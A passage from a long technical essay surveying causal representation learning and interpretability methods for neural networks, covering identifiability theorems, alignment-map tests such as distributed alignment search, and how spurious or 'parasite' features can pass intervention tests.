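Suppose a camera films many pairs of particles. A learner could describe each pair by the two positions or by their sum and difference, which are just as independent. If an assistant makes one dataset by moving the first particle to a random place and another by doing the same with the second, the theorems for perfect interventions imply that the learner can identify the positions. If a machine instead randomizes the sum without changing the difference in one dataset, and the difference without changing the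 sum in the other, the same theorems imply that the learner can identify the sum and difference.

Moving one particle changes both the sum and the difference, so the learner in the first laboratory can reject them as the variables only by assuming that each dataset comes from an intervention on a single variable. The theorems therefore identify the variables from a set of changes, each assumed to affect only one variable. They give no independent reason to regard moving one particle as the simpler change.

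Ahuja and colleagues' theorem doesn't require an intervention, because its proof uses only the fact that one variable is constant. They note that a learner can instead select pictures with the same background color from an ordinary collection. By the same reasoning, a learner that selects footage in which the positions add up to 7 will recover their sum without anyone moving anything.

Even so, the assumption that each change affects one variable can be tested. If the first laboratory adds a dataset in which the machine randomizes the sum, no pair of independent variables can explain all three datasets as changes to one variable each. The more kinds of change fit a single set of variables, the stronger the evidence that those variables suit that family of changes.

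Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that causal models need some assumption of this sort to be testable. In their opening dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar sets B to 5, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A, and she accepts an experiment only when its result matches her prediction. By this standard, no experiment could refute a causal model that fits the data from before the intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that every rule for matching actions to interventions has this defect if it satisfies a list of plausible requirements.

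One remedy is to require each action to count as an intervention on a single variable. In one version of the cholesterol example, heart disease equals 2·LDL − HDL plus noise, and LDL and HDL are independent with equal variance. In the population, each additional unit of total cholesterol is associated with half a unit more heart disease on average. A treatment that raises LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by one unit and heart disease by two. If the treatment must count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, this result refutes the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease with an effect of one half. If researchers may say that the treatment also acted on heart disease directly, they can keep the model. But the remedy can also lead them to reject sensible models when some available actions change several variables.

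Another remedy is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, but the causal conclusion then depends on what "simplest" means. Jørgensen and colleagues describe three places on the left of a room, two with a reward and one with a penalty. If the simplest way of going left is to choose a place at random, going left brings a reward two times in three. If the simplest way is to walk to the nearest place, which has the penalty, going left always brings the penalty.

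Theorems that allow several variables to change at once come closer to determining the choice of variables from the data alone. Suppose nobody intervenes on the particles, but different environments scatter them by different amounts. In one environment, the first position has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. The covariance between the sum and the difference is then 1 − 4 = −3, so a graph of the sum and difference needs an arrow between them or a hidden common cause. The positions remain independent in every environment. A preference for sparse graphs, which Ng and colleagues' method includes, therefore favors the positions, without anyone having to specify which change affected which variable. This resembles Woodward's preference for few arrows and stable relationships, applied to many settings at once.

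The result still depends on the environments. If they had changed the spread of the sum and the spread of the difference separately, the same preference would have favored the sum and difference. The theorems therefore solve the problem of redescription for a learner who has the relevant family of changes, and leave it open for a learner who doesn't know which changes are relevant. (Work on natural latents looks for variables in a different way, by asking which ones different parts of the data carry in common.)

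This matters for AI because there is less agreement about what counts as changing one thing. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers might train the model on human ratings of its answers or on feedback based on written principles. Common practice does not settle whether these are the same intervention, or which other traits of the model should stay fixed. The variables that a learner recovers from one family of training changes may not vary separately under another.

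### Tests on real systems

The theorems apply to unlimited data that meet their assumptions exactly. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a physical device whose causal variables they controlled, a tunnel with a colored light at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, light sensors and a camera. The latent variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. They chose these settings to fit each method's assumptions about causal structure, so they were mainly testing the assumptions about f. They also ran the methods on simulated images and sensor readings without the real device's noise.

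Buchholz and colleagues' method received 10,000 images from each of six environments. The average correlation between the recovered variables and the true ones, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. On real images, the method also returned very different graphs across five runs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise in the images, since the method assumes that f has none.

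A method by Yao and colleagues compares different views of the same situation to recover the variables they share, as a block. It recovered the light's colors from the camera and light sensors, but not the filter angles from the camera and angle sensors, even though each angle sensor measures its filter's angle almost perfectly. A third method, CITRIS, uses sequences over time and information about which variable each intervention targets. It failed on both real and simulated data. On average, the learned variables meant to match each true variable explained 9% of its variation on real data and 12% on simulated data.

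These failures don't contradict the theorems. A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because its training doesn't find the solution the theorem describes. Noise explains the failure of Buchholz and colleagues' method fairly well. For the other two methods, which did about as badly on simulated data, Gamella and colleagues couldn't separate the possible causes. They conclude that theory is not the field's only bottleneck, and that researchers need to work more on making the methods reliable.

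Researchers have few other tests of this kind, because they rarely know the true causal variables behind real data. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images and videos with known causes. Using that benchmark, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* that the benefit of causal constraints depends strongly on the training task, such as reconstructing an image or filling in its missing parts. They could not have used an identifiability theorem to choose the task.

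Other work has narrowed the goal. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) treats learned variables as imperfect measurements of the true ones and evaluates them by whether they support correct causal conclusions. Its tests include real ecological videos. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) improve estimates from limited, noisy data, but they assume that f is linear and that the graph and intervention targets are known. They test their method on synthetic data and partly synthetic single-cell data.

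Gamella and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on images from the light tunnel, labelled with the correct settings. It reliably recovered all five settings, including the filter angles that Yao and colleagues' method missed with the same network architecture. The images therefore contained the information, but it was much easier to extract when the labels supplied the variables.

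## Testing whether a neural network implements an algorithm

Interpretability researchers often choose the variables themselves. They guess an algorithm that a network might be using, then look for the algorithm's variables among the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons compute for each input.

A common test case is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thinking in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, x₁ and x₂, then x₃ and x₄, and has to judge whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, L and R. L is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and R is defined the same way for the second pair. The algorithm answers yes if L = R. But a network could get the right answers another way, such as by memorizing them, so correct answers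 alone don't show that it computes L and R.

### The procedure

The usual test has four steps.

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model. Here the equations give L from x₁ and x₂, R from x₃ and x₄, and the answer from L and R. The model also predicts what the answer would be if someone set L or R from outside.
2. Choose a layer of the network and a class of alignment maps. An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the layer's activations as an equally long list of new coordinates. The researcher assigns some coordinates to L, some to R, and leaves the rest unassigned.
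3. Train the map. The standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS), runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input. It replaces the base's coordinates for L with the source's, converts the result back into activations, and lets the network finish its calculation. Over many such cases, it adjusts the map until the network's answers match what the algorithm would give under the same intervention. The network's own weights stay fixed.
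4. Score the map on new cases. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of them in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) compare three classes of map in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so L and R must each have their own neurons, which the researcher only has to find. The linear map is a rotation, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the activations. For nonlinear maps, they use a second neural network that is invertible, meaning its inputs can be recovered from its outputs, and they add layers to make the map more complex.

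### One interchange intervention

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network for this task by hand. In a version adapted from theirs, each object is a number, and the first layer has four neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The sum a = h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, and b = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second. The later layers compute |a − b| − 0.99(a + b) and output "no" if the result is above zero. The identity map is enough here, with h₁ and h₂ assigned to L, and h₃ and h₄ to R.

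Let the base input be (1, 1, 0, 1), in which only the first pair matches. The first layer's activations are (0, 0, 0, 1), so the final result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is no. Let the source input be (1, 0, 1, 1), in which only the second pair matches. Its activations are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the answer is again no.

Suppose we copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run. The activations become (1, 0, 0, 1), so the result is 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 and the network answers yes. With L copied from the source and R unchanged, neither pair matches, so L = R and the algorithm also answers yes. The network answered no in both original runs, so this yes can't have come from either one. This is some evidence that h₁ and h₂ play the role of L.

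Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. For example, two neurons might store (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, much like the mixtures of Spirtes's particle positions. Copying either neuron's value from another input would then affect both comparisons, so the identity map would fail, but a rotation by 45 degrees would recover a and b. In earlier work on a trained network, Geiger and coauthors could not match L and R to separate groups of neurons until they rotated the layer.

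### How a map can supply the algorithm

With a more powerful map, a network can pass the test without using the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes both L, as before, and the final answer A directly from the four objects. It outputs A without using L, so setting L from outside never changes the output.

A map can keep L but replace A with R′, which is 1 if L and A agree and 0 if they don't. This loses no information, and R′ equals R in every ordinary run. Suppose the first pair match in the base input and the second pair do not, so L = 1, A = 0 and R′ = 0. In the source input, the first pair differ, so L = 0. Copying this value of L into the base run while holding R′ at 0 leaves both at 0. The map then has to convert these values back into L and A. Since R′ = 0 means that L and A disagree, A must be 1, and the circuit answers yes.

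With this map, the circuit gives the algorithm's answer in every case, so its IIA is 100%. As in Hall's example, the verdict reverses because a different variable stays fixed, here "L and A agree" instead of A. The map itself compares L with R when it converts the coordinates back. A rotation could not have done this, because it can only form weighted sums, and R′ is L times A if we write yes and no as 1 and −1.

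Sutter and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for almost any network. Their theorem states that, for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm under every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of texts and digital images.
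- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
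- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The proof is simplest for one layer and an algorithm with one intermediate variable. Since the inputs can be listed and each produces a different pattern of activations, the map can assign each pattern a code number and write a version of that number into every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value the algorithm's variable would have.

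An interchange intervention puts the source input's code into one coordinate and leaves the base input's code in the others. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so a researcher can define the map to convert it into any unused pattern of activations. The two codes together determine the answer the algorithm would give, so the researcher can choose a pattern that makes the network give the same answer. An unused pattern is always available because each answer has a continuous region of patterns and there are only countably many combinations.

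This works even if the network has no variable like L, because the map contains the whole algorithm and the network only has to produce each answer from some pattern of activations. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information.

### Trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran the test, first on small networks with three layers of 16 neurons. After training, the networks answered the two-pair task correctly in over 99% of cases.

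The conclusion about where the network represents L and R depended on the class of map. With linear maps, the IIA for these variables was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, so a researcher might conclude that the network compares the pairs early on and has discarded the separate results by the third layer. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. However, the most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

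The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben met at the station, and Ben gave the ticket to", where the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, but those with 31 million and 70 million do not.

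Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The IIA was perfect or nearly perfect for models with random weights, and somewhat lower for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. None of these models can do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. A network that gives wrong answers in ordinary runs can't match the algorithm exactly, but it can still score well on answers after an intervention.

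The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had a near-perfect IIA before, during and after that point, so its IIA could not be used to tell whether the model had learned anything. One-layer and two-layer maps reached a perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

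This is some reason to trust linear maps more, because their score at least depended on what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

The nonlinear maps also failed in two tests. The first used a third algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies x₁ into its only intermediate variable and then computes the answer in one step. Every class of map scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The network's activations seem to contain x₁, and Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were too small to use it. They also tested the language models with names they had not used to train the map, and the IIA was low because the map had learned to handle particular names rather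 than the order in which any two names appear.

### Many explanations of one network

Sutter and colleagues fit one algorithm to many networks, including ones that can't do the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for every explanation of a single network. The researchers trained a network small enough that they could search nearly all the candidate explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

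They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone. They tested every candidate and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into "0" and "1". The dividing line can often go in several places. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the line falls between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it falls between 1 and 2. They kept every interpretation that was consistent through the whole circuit, which gave an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

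They also tried the procedure described above, starting from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The search did not use rotations or nonlinear maps, so restricting the map in this way doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers but did not remove the problem of multiple interpretations.

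The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network therefore has at least 3,209.

Some of this variety may be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models seem to have several interchangeable routes for the same calculation, rather than separate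 mechanisms for common and rare words, and the extraction method finds one of these routes somewhat arbitrarily. The same tests can detect separate mechanisms, as they did in small networks that used two.

Two explanations that name different algorithms are harder to reconcile. One might say that a network computes XOR from "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", while another says it uses "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1". In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed the candidates to one. They suggest that researchers could instead accept any explanation that helps to predict and control the network, or require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out.

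*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models use the same algorithm without specifying what that algorithm is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. If the models share an algorithm, a variant of the first model should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first. On the task of completing sentences with a name, agreement on this measure averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The method still depends on a choice of map, because it counts two models as similar if a linear function can turn one's activations into the other's.

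### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Putnam and Searle that, if any map is allowed, almost any physical system implements any program. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps, and if every map is allowed, the claim that the network implements the algorithm is true but may explain very little.

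They argue that even this weak claim has some value, because the map gives a researcher full control over the network in the algorithm's terms. The map does give that control, but in the circuit that ignores L, using it just means working out the right answer and writing it into A. Anyone who can overwrite the network's activations could do that without knowing how the network works.

Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts behavior in new situations. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the earlier success did not come from a general grasp of "same" and "different". A map fitted to particular inputs gives no such prediction, because nothing determines how it applies to new inputs.

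Testing on unseen inputs is therefore the most direct safeguard. As the failure with new names shows, it can reveal that a map has only memorized cases. It works best when the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that should not matter to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others used linear maps to find the variables in a model's calculation. Those variables helped predict how well the model would do on altered versions of a task, such as when a price was in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

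Another safeguard is to limit how complex the map can be. One argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read information stored linearly, so the network is more likely to use a variable found this way. But the limit can also make the test miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by giving each position a different order of magnitude, which no linear map can separate. When they wrote, nobody had found a clear case of this in a large pretrained language model. Work on spurious features has found that even a linear map can pass the test for the wrong reasons.

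Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, which are small models trained to read a fact from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the fact instead of reading it. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize and reporting accuracy at each level of probe complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. Reporting the IIA for several classes of map would at least let readers see how much the result depends on the choice of class.

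### Fixing the map in advance

The method in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) keeps some of a network's neurons and replaces each of the others with a constant or a weighted sum of the kept neurons. The resulting smaller network serves as the higher-level causal model. Interchange interventions copy the kept neurons' activations directly, without a trained map that could introduce an algorithm the network doesn't implement.

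Asiaee also proves a lower limit on the IIA. A network gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest. If the highest score always leads the next by at least γ, then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²,

where D is the average squared change in the scores when the smaller network replaces the original, under the same interventions. If the lead is at least 2 and D is 0.05, for example, the IIA is at least 95%. When the lead is very small, the formula guarantees nothing, because even a slight change in the scores could change the answer.

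The choice of neurons must not depend on arbitrary units. In many networks, multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. One existing method keeps the neurons whose activations vary most, so this rescaling can change which ones it keeps. When Asiaee applied such rescalings, the method's selections before and after overlapped no more than random selections would. Asiaee's own score also uses the outgoing weights, and it gave the same selection every time.

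With the map fixed, the smaller network's variables are individual neurons, so the method can't find L and R if they are spread across a layer. The method also produces a smaller network that may still need explaining, rather than an algorithm that a person could read.

### Sorting inputs by where the explanation holds

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep the trained map but try to identify the inputs for which an explanation holds, rather than relying on a single average score. They call two inputs interchangeable if copying the variable's value from either input to the other gives the answer the algorithm predicts, and they look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are interchangeable.

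In their main example, they trained a small language model to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each of the three statements is true half of the time. They looked for the final answer in the model's activations and found a candidate in a middle layer with an IIA of about 78%. This is well above chance, but a researcher could not tell from the average alone whether the explanation was roughly right everywhere or wrong in some particular way.

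The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o₁ and o₂" was true or false. The candidate tracked only o₃, which is the same as the final answer whenever "o₁ and o₂" is false. Copying o₃ gives the same result as copying the whole answer if the source and base inputs come from the same group, but it can fail if they come from different groups. When o₃ is false in the source input, the correct result depends on whether "o₁ and o₂" is true in the source input, but the model uses the value of "o₁ and o₂" from the base input.

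This accounts for most of the score. Suppose the three statements are independent and each is true half the time. In half of all cases, o₃ is true in the source and the answer is yes either way. In the other half, the result is right only if "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both inputs. Since "o₁ and o₂" is true a quarter of the time, the values agree with probability 1/16 + 9/16 = 10/16. A variable that tracked only o₃ would therefore have an IIA of 0.5 + 0.5 × 10/16, or about 81%.

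Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" to the algorithm as a separate variable. Using DAS, they found it elsewhere in the model with a near-perfect score. They had started with only the final answer, and by repeating this process they recovered the rest of the algorithm's structure. As with total cholesterol, they solved the problem by splitting a merged variable, and they used the groups to identify where to split it.

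Sorting inputs in this way can also make a poor explanation look good, because almost any explanation holds for some inputs and the method selects exactly those. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input will belong to. A researcher who can't predict this knows only which of the tested inputs the explanation happened to fit. In their example, the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃ were enough to predict an input's group.

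## Detecting spurious features that pass intervention tests

Even a linear map can join two unrelated parts of a network into one variable that passes an intervention test. Many researchers allow only linear maps or rotations, because a nonlinear map can fit almost any algorithm to a network, and then trust a high IIA. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses rotations and takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

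### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network of three neurons to explain the problem. For an input x, the neurons have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

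Suppose a researcher describes the first two neurons by their sum S = h₁ + h₂ and their difference D = h₁ − h₂. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying S from the source run sets it to 5 while D stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied h₃. S therefore seems to carry the input, even though h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ never varies with the input.

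Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used DAS to look for a direction (a weighted sum of activations) that records which name came first. They searched the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

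The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after copying. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The figures in brackets show how often its answer switched to the wrong name.

| What the researchers copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
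| All activations at that place | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, all three interventions had similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, the effect mostly vanished without the disconnected part. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any feed-forward layer between a component that writes a variable to the residual stream and one that reads it.

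### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can also make a good variable fail the test. In the three-neuron network, raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part. Without that part, copying from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

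The same calculation leaves S with 40% of its effect, so here the test ranks the suspect variable above the good one. If the researcher rescales what is left of each direction to length 1, both variables keep their full effect, so the test still fails to single out h₃.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the network can be correctly described in more than one way. In terms of S and D, the output is S − D + h₃, or x − x + x. In this description, the network holds three copies of the input, two of which cancel, and S is as real as h₃.

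Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network but not for GPT-2. They argue that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from components with different functions. They also think that strong features that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. This second argument resembles the faithfulness assumption, but it is weaker than it looks because adding and subtracting a disconnected and a dormant direction always produces such a pair. The result with random weights is better evidence. If such a direction exists regardless of what the layer has learned, we can infer little about that learning from finding it.

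The two groups disagree less about the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that a model's preference can halve without changing a single answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three such shifts together would change the answer. In their own search, Wu and colleagues obtained an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, so in this case a researcher who trusted only a high IIA would have looked in the right place, the residual stream.

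### States the network does not normally reach

Copying S sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 for every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "divergent representations" for activations that an intervention produces but ordinary inputs do not.

Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough copying of this kind produces states outside nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured divergence in three common methods, including a version of DAS.

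Some divergence is harmless, such as a change in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Divergence is more harmful when it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. In one of their examples, a layer has four activations (a, b, c, d). Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). A neuron in the next layer computes max(0, a + b − c − d), which is 0 in all four cases.

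To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the silent neuron to 0.5. The network answers A, as intended, but only because of the silent neuron, which does not contribute to any ordinary A answer.

The damage can also appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, another activation never triggers a third answer, C, at values below 1 before the intervention. After the intervention, any value above 0.75 triggers C. A researcher who tests only contexts where that activation is low will see nothing wrong.

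Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by training the map with a penalty that pulls each altered state toward the average of the ordinary states with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. On a synthetic task, maps trained with a version of the penalty worked better on classes they had not seen, and maps with more divergence tended to do worse on those classes. But even a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Whether divergence is harmful depends partly on what the researcher is claiming, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

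### Parasite features

A spurious variable can have a high score even without a dormant direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin *Parasite Features* with a thought experiment about an ordinary English language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one and gender has no influence on its verbs.

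Let g be the new neuron, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be the direction that controls the verb, so that the model writes "are" if n is above 0.5 and "is" if n is below −0.5. For singular subjects, n is about −1, so the model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

We can now replace n with n′ = n − 1.2g without losing information. For the man, n′ is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. If we copy the woman's g into the man's run and hold n′ at 0.2, n becomes 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because of how we defined n′. The greenhouse example had the same structure, with a mixture of height and sunlight in place of height.

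Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. Real networks need no inert neuron, because they often have a direction that separates inputs by gender for some other purpose, such as choosing a pronoun. A linear map can join two directions in this way under three conditions:

1. A steering direction exists. Beyond a threshold on one side the network gives one kind of output, and beyond a threshold on the other side it gives the other kind.
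2. A discriminative direction exists, along which the two groups of inputs are clearly apart.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the groups are compact enough. Some multiplier, like the 1.2 above, must be large enough for every copy between groups to cross the threshold, but small enough for no copy within a group to cross it.

For example, suppose g lies between −1.1 and −0.9 for men and between 0.9 and 1.1 for women, and n lies between −1.2 and −0.8 for everyone. A copy from a woman to a man raises g by at least 1.8 and must raise n by up to 1.7, so the multiplier must exceed 1.7/1.8, or about 0.94. A copy between two women changes g by at most 0.2 and must not change n by more than 0.3, so the multiplier must be below 1.5. Any value between these limits works. The three conditions do not require the network to use gender when it chooses a verb.

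A rotation cannot enlarge a difference, so it needs groups that are further apart. In the example, g would have to be more than 1.7 from zero for everyone, instead of 0.9. The limit on variation within each group is also stricter. Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can produce a parasite feature when these conditions hold, so allowing only rotations makes such features rarer but does not rule them out.

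### Gender and verbs, carrying and sums

The case studies use maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the activations and then applies an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates. The researchers copy only the first coordinate.

An experiment on Pythia-1b tested whether a learned map could find a variable that follows a nonsensical rule: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new ones. When the two subjects had the same gender, the correct result was no change. Intervening on the learned coordinate shifted the model's choice of verb toward the one the rule requires, more strongly than a plain rotation did. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation worked about as well as the more flexible map, and in the best layer it shifted the odds between singular and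 plural verbs about 12-fold.

This rule is easy to reject because in ordinary runs the model writes "is" for women too. The second case is more misleading. When Llama-3.1-8b completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91, it may well use a variable that records whether to carry a one from 7 + 4. Copying that variable from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer to 81.

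Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry in this model with rotations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure. Its best rotations for the carry in four-digit problems gave the predicted answer for 1.6% of new pairs in one version of a model and 12.5% in another. After such failures, researchers will be tempted to try a more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues did so and found a coordinate in layer 20 that reliably changed the tens digit as predicted, including on new sums.

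In this case they cannot call the feature spurious on the grounds that its two halves are unrelated, because carrying does affect the tens digit. Their definition also requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term they do not fully formalize. The argument that the feature is spurious therefore depends on further checks.

### Checks and what they can miss

The most informative check is to plot the output across the space that the intervention uses. Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen prompts to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed at each point. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved a prompt in the other direction, away from both groups.

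The same plot for a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural, showed each group of inputs in the region that produced the matching verb form. The direction that separated the inputs therefore also steered the output.

In the parasite plots, the discriminative and steering directions were at right angles. The angle is a less reliable sign than the position of the groups, because stretching one coordinate changes the angle. This kind of plot also cannot show a variable that occupies dozens of coordinates.

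A quicker test based on the same idea is to copy all the coordinates at once. In the example with the added neuron, copying both g and n′ from the woman to the man leaves n at −1, and the verb stays singular. In the three-neuron network, copying both S and D leaves the output at 1. Copying the first coordinate has an effect only while the second keeps its old value. However, copying everything would also have no effect if the network contained two mechanisms that cancel, so this test cannot settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu.

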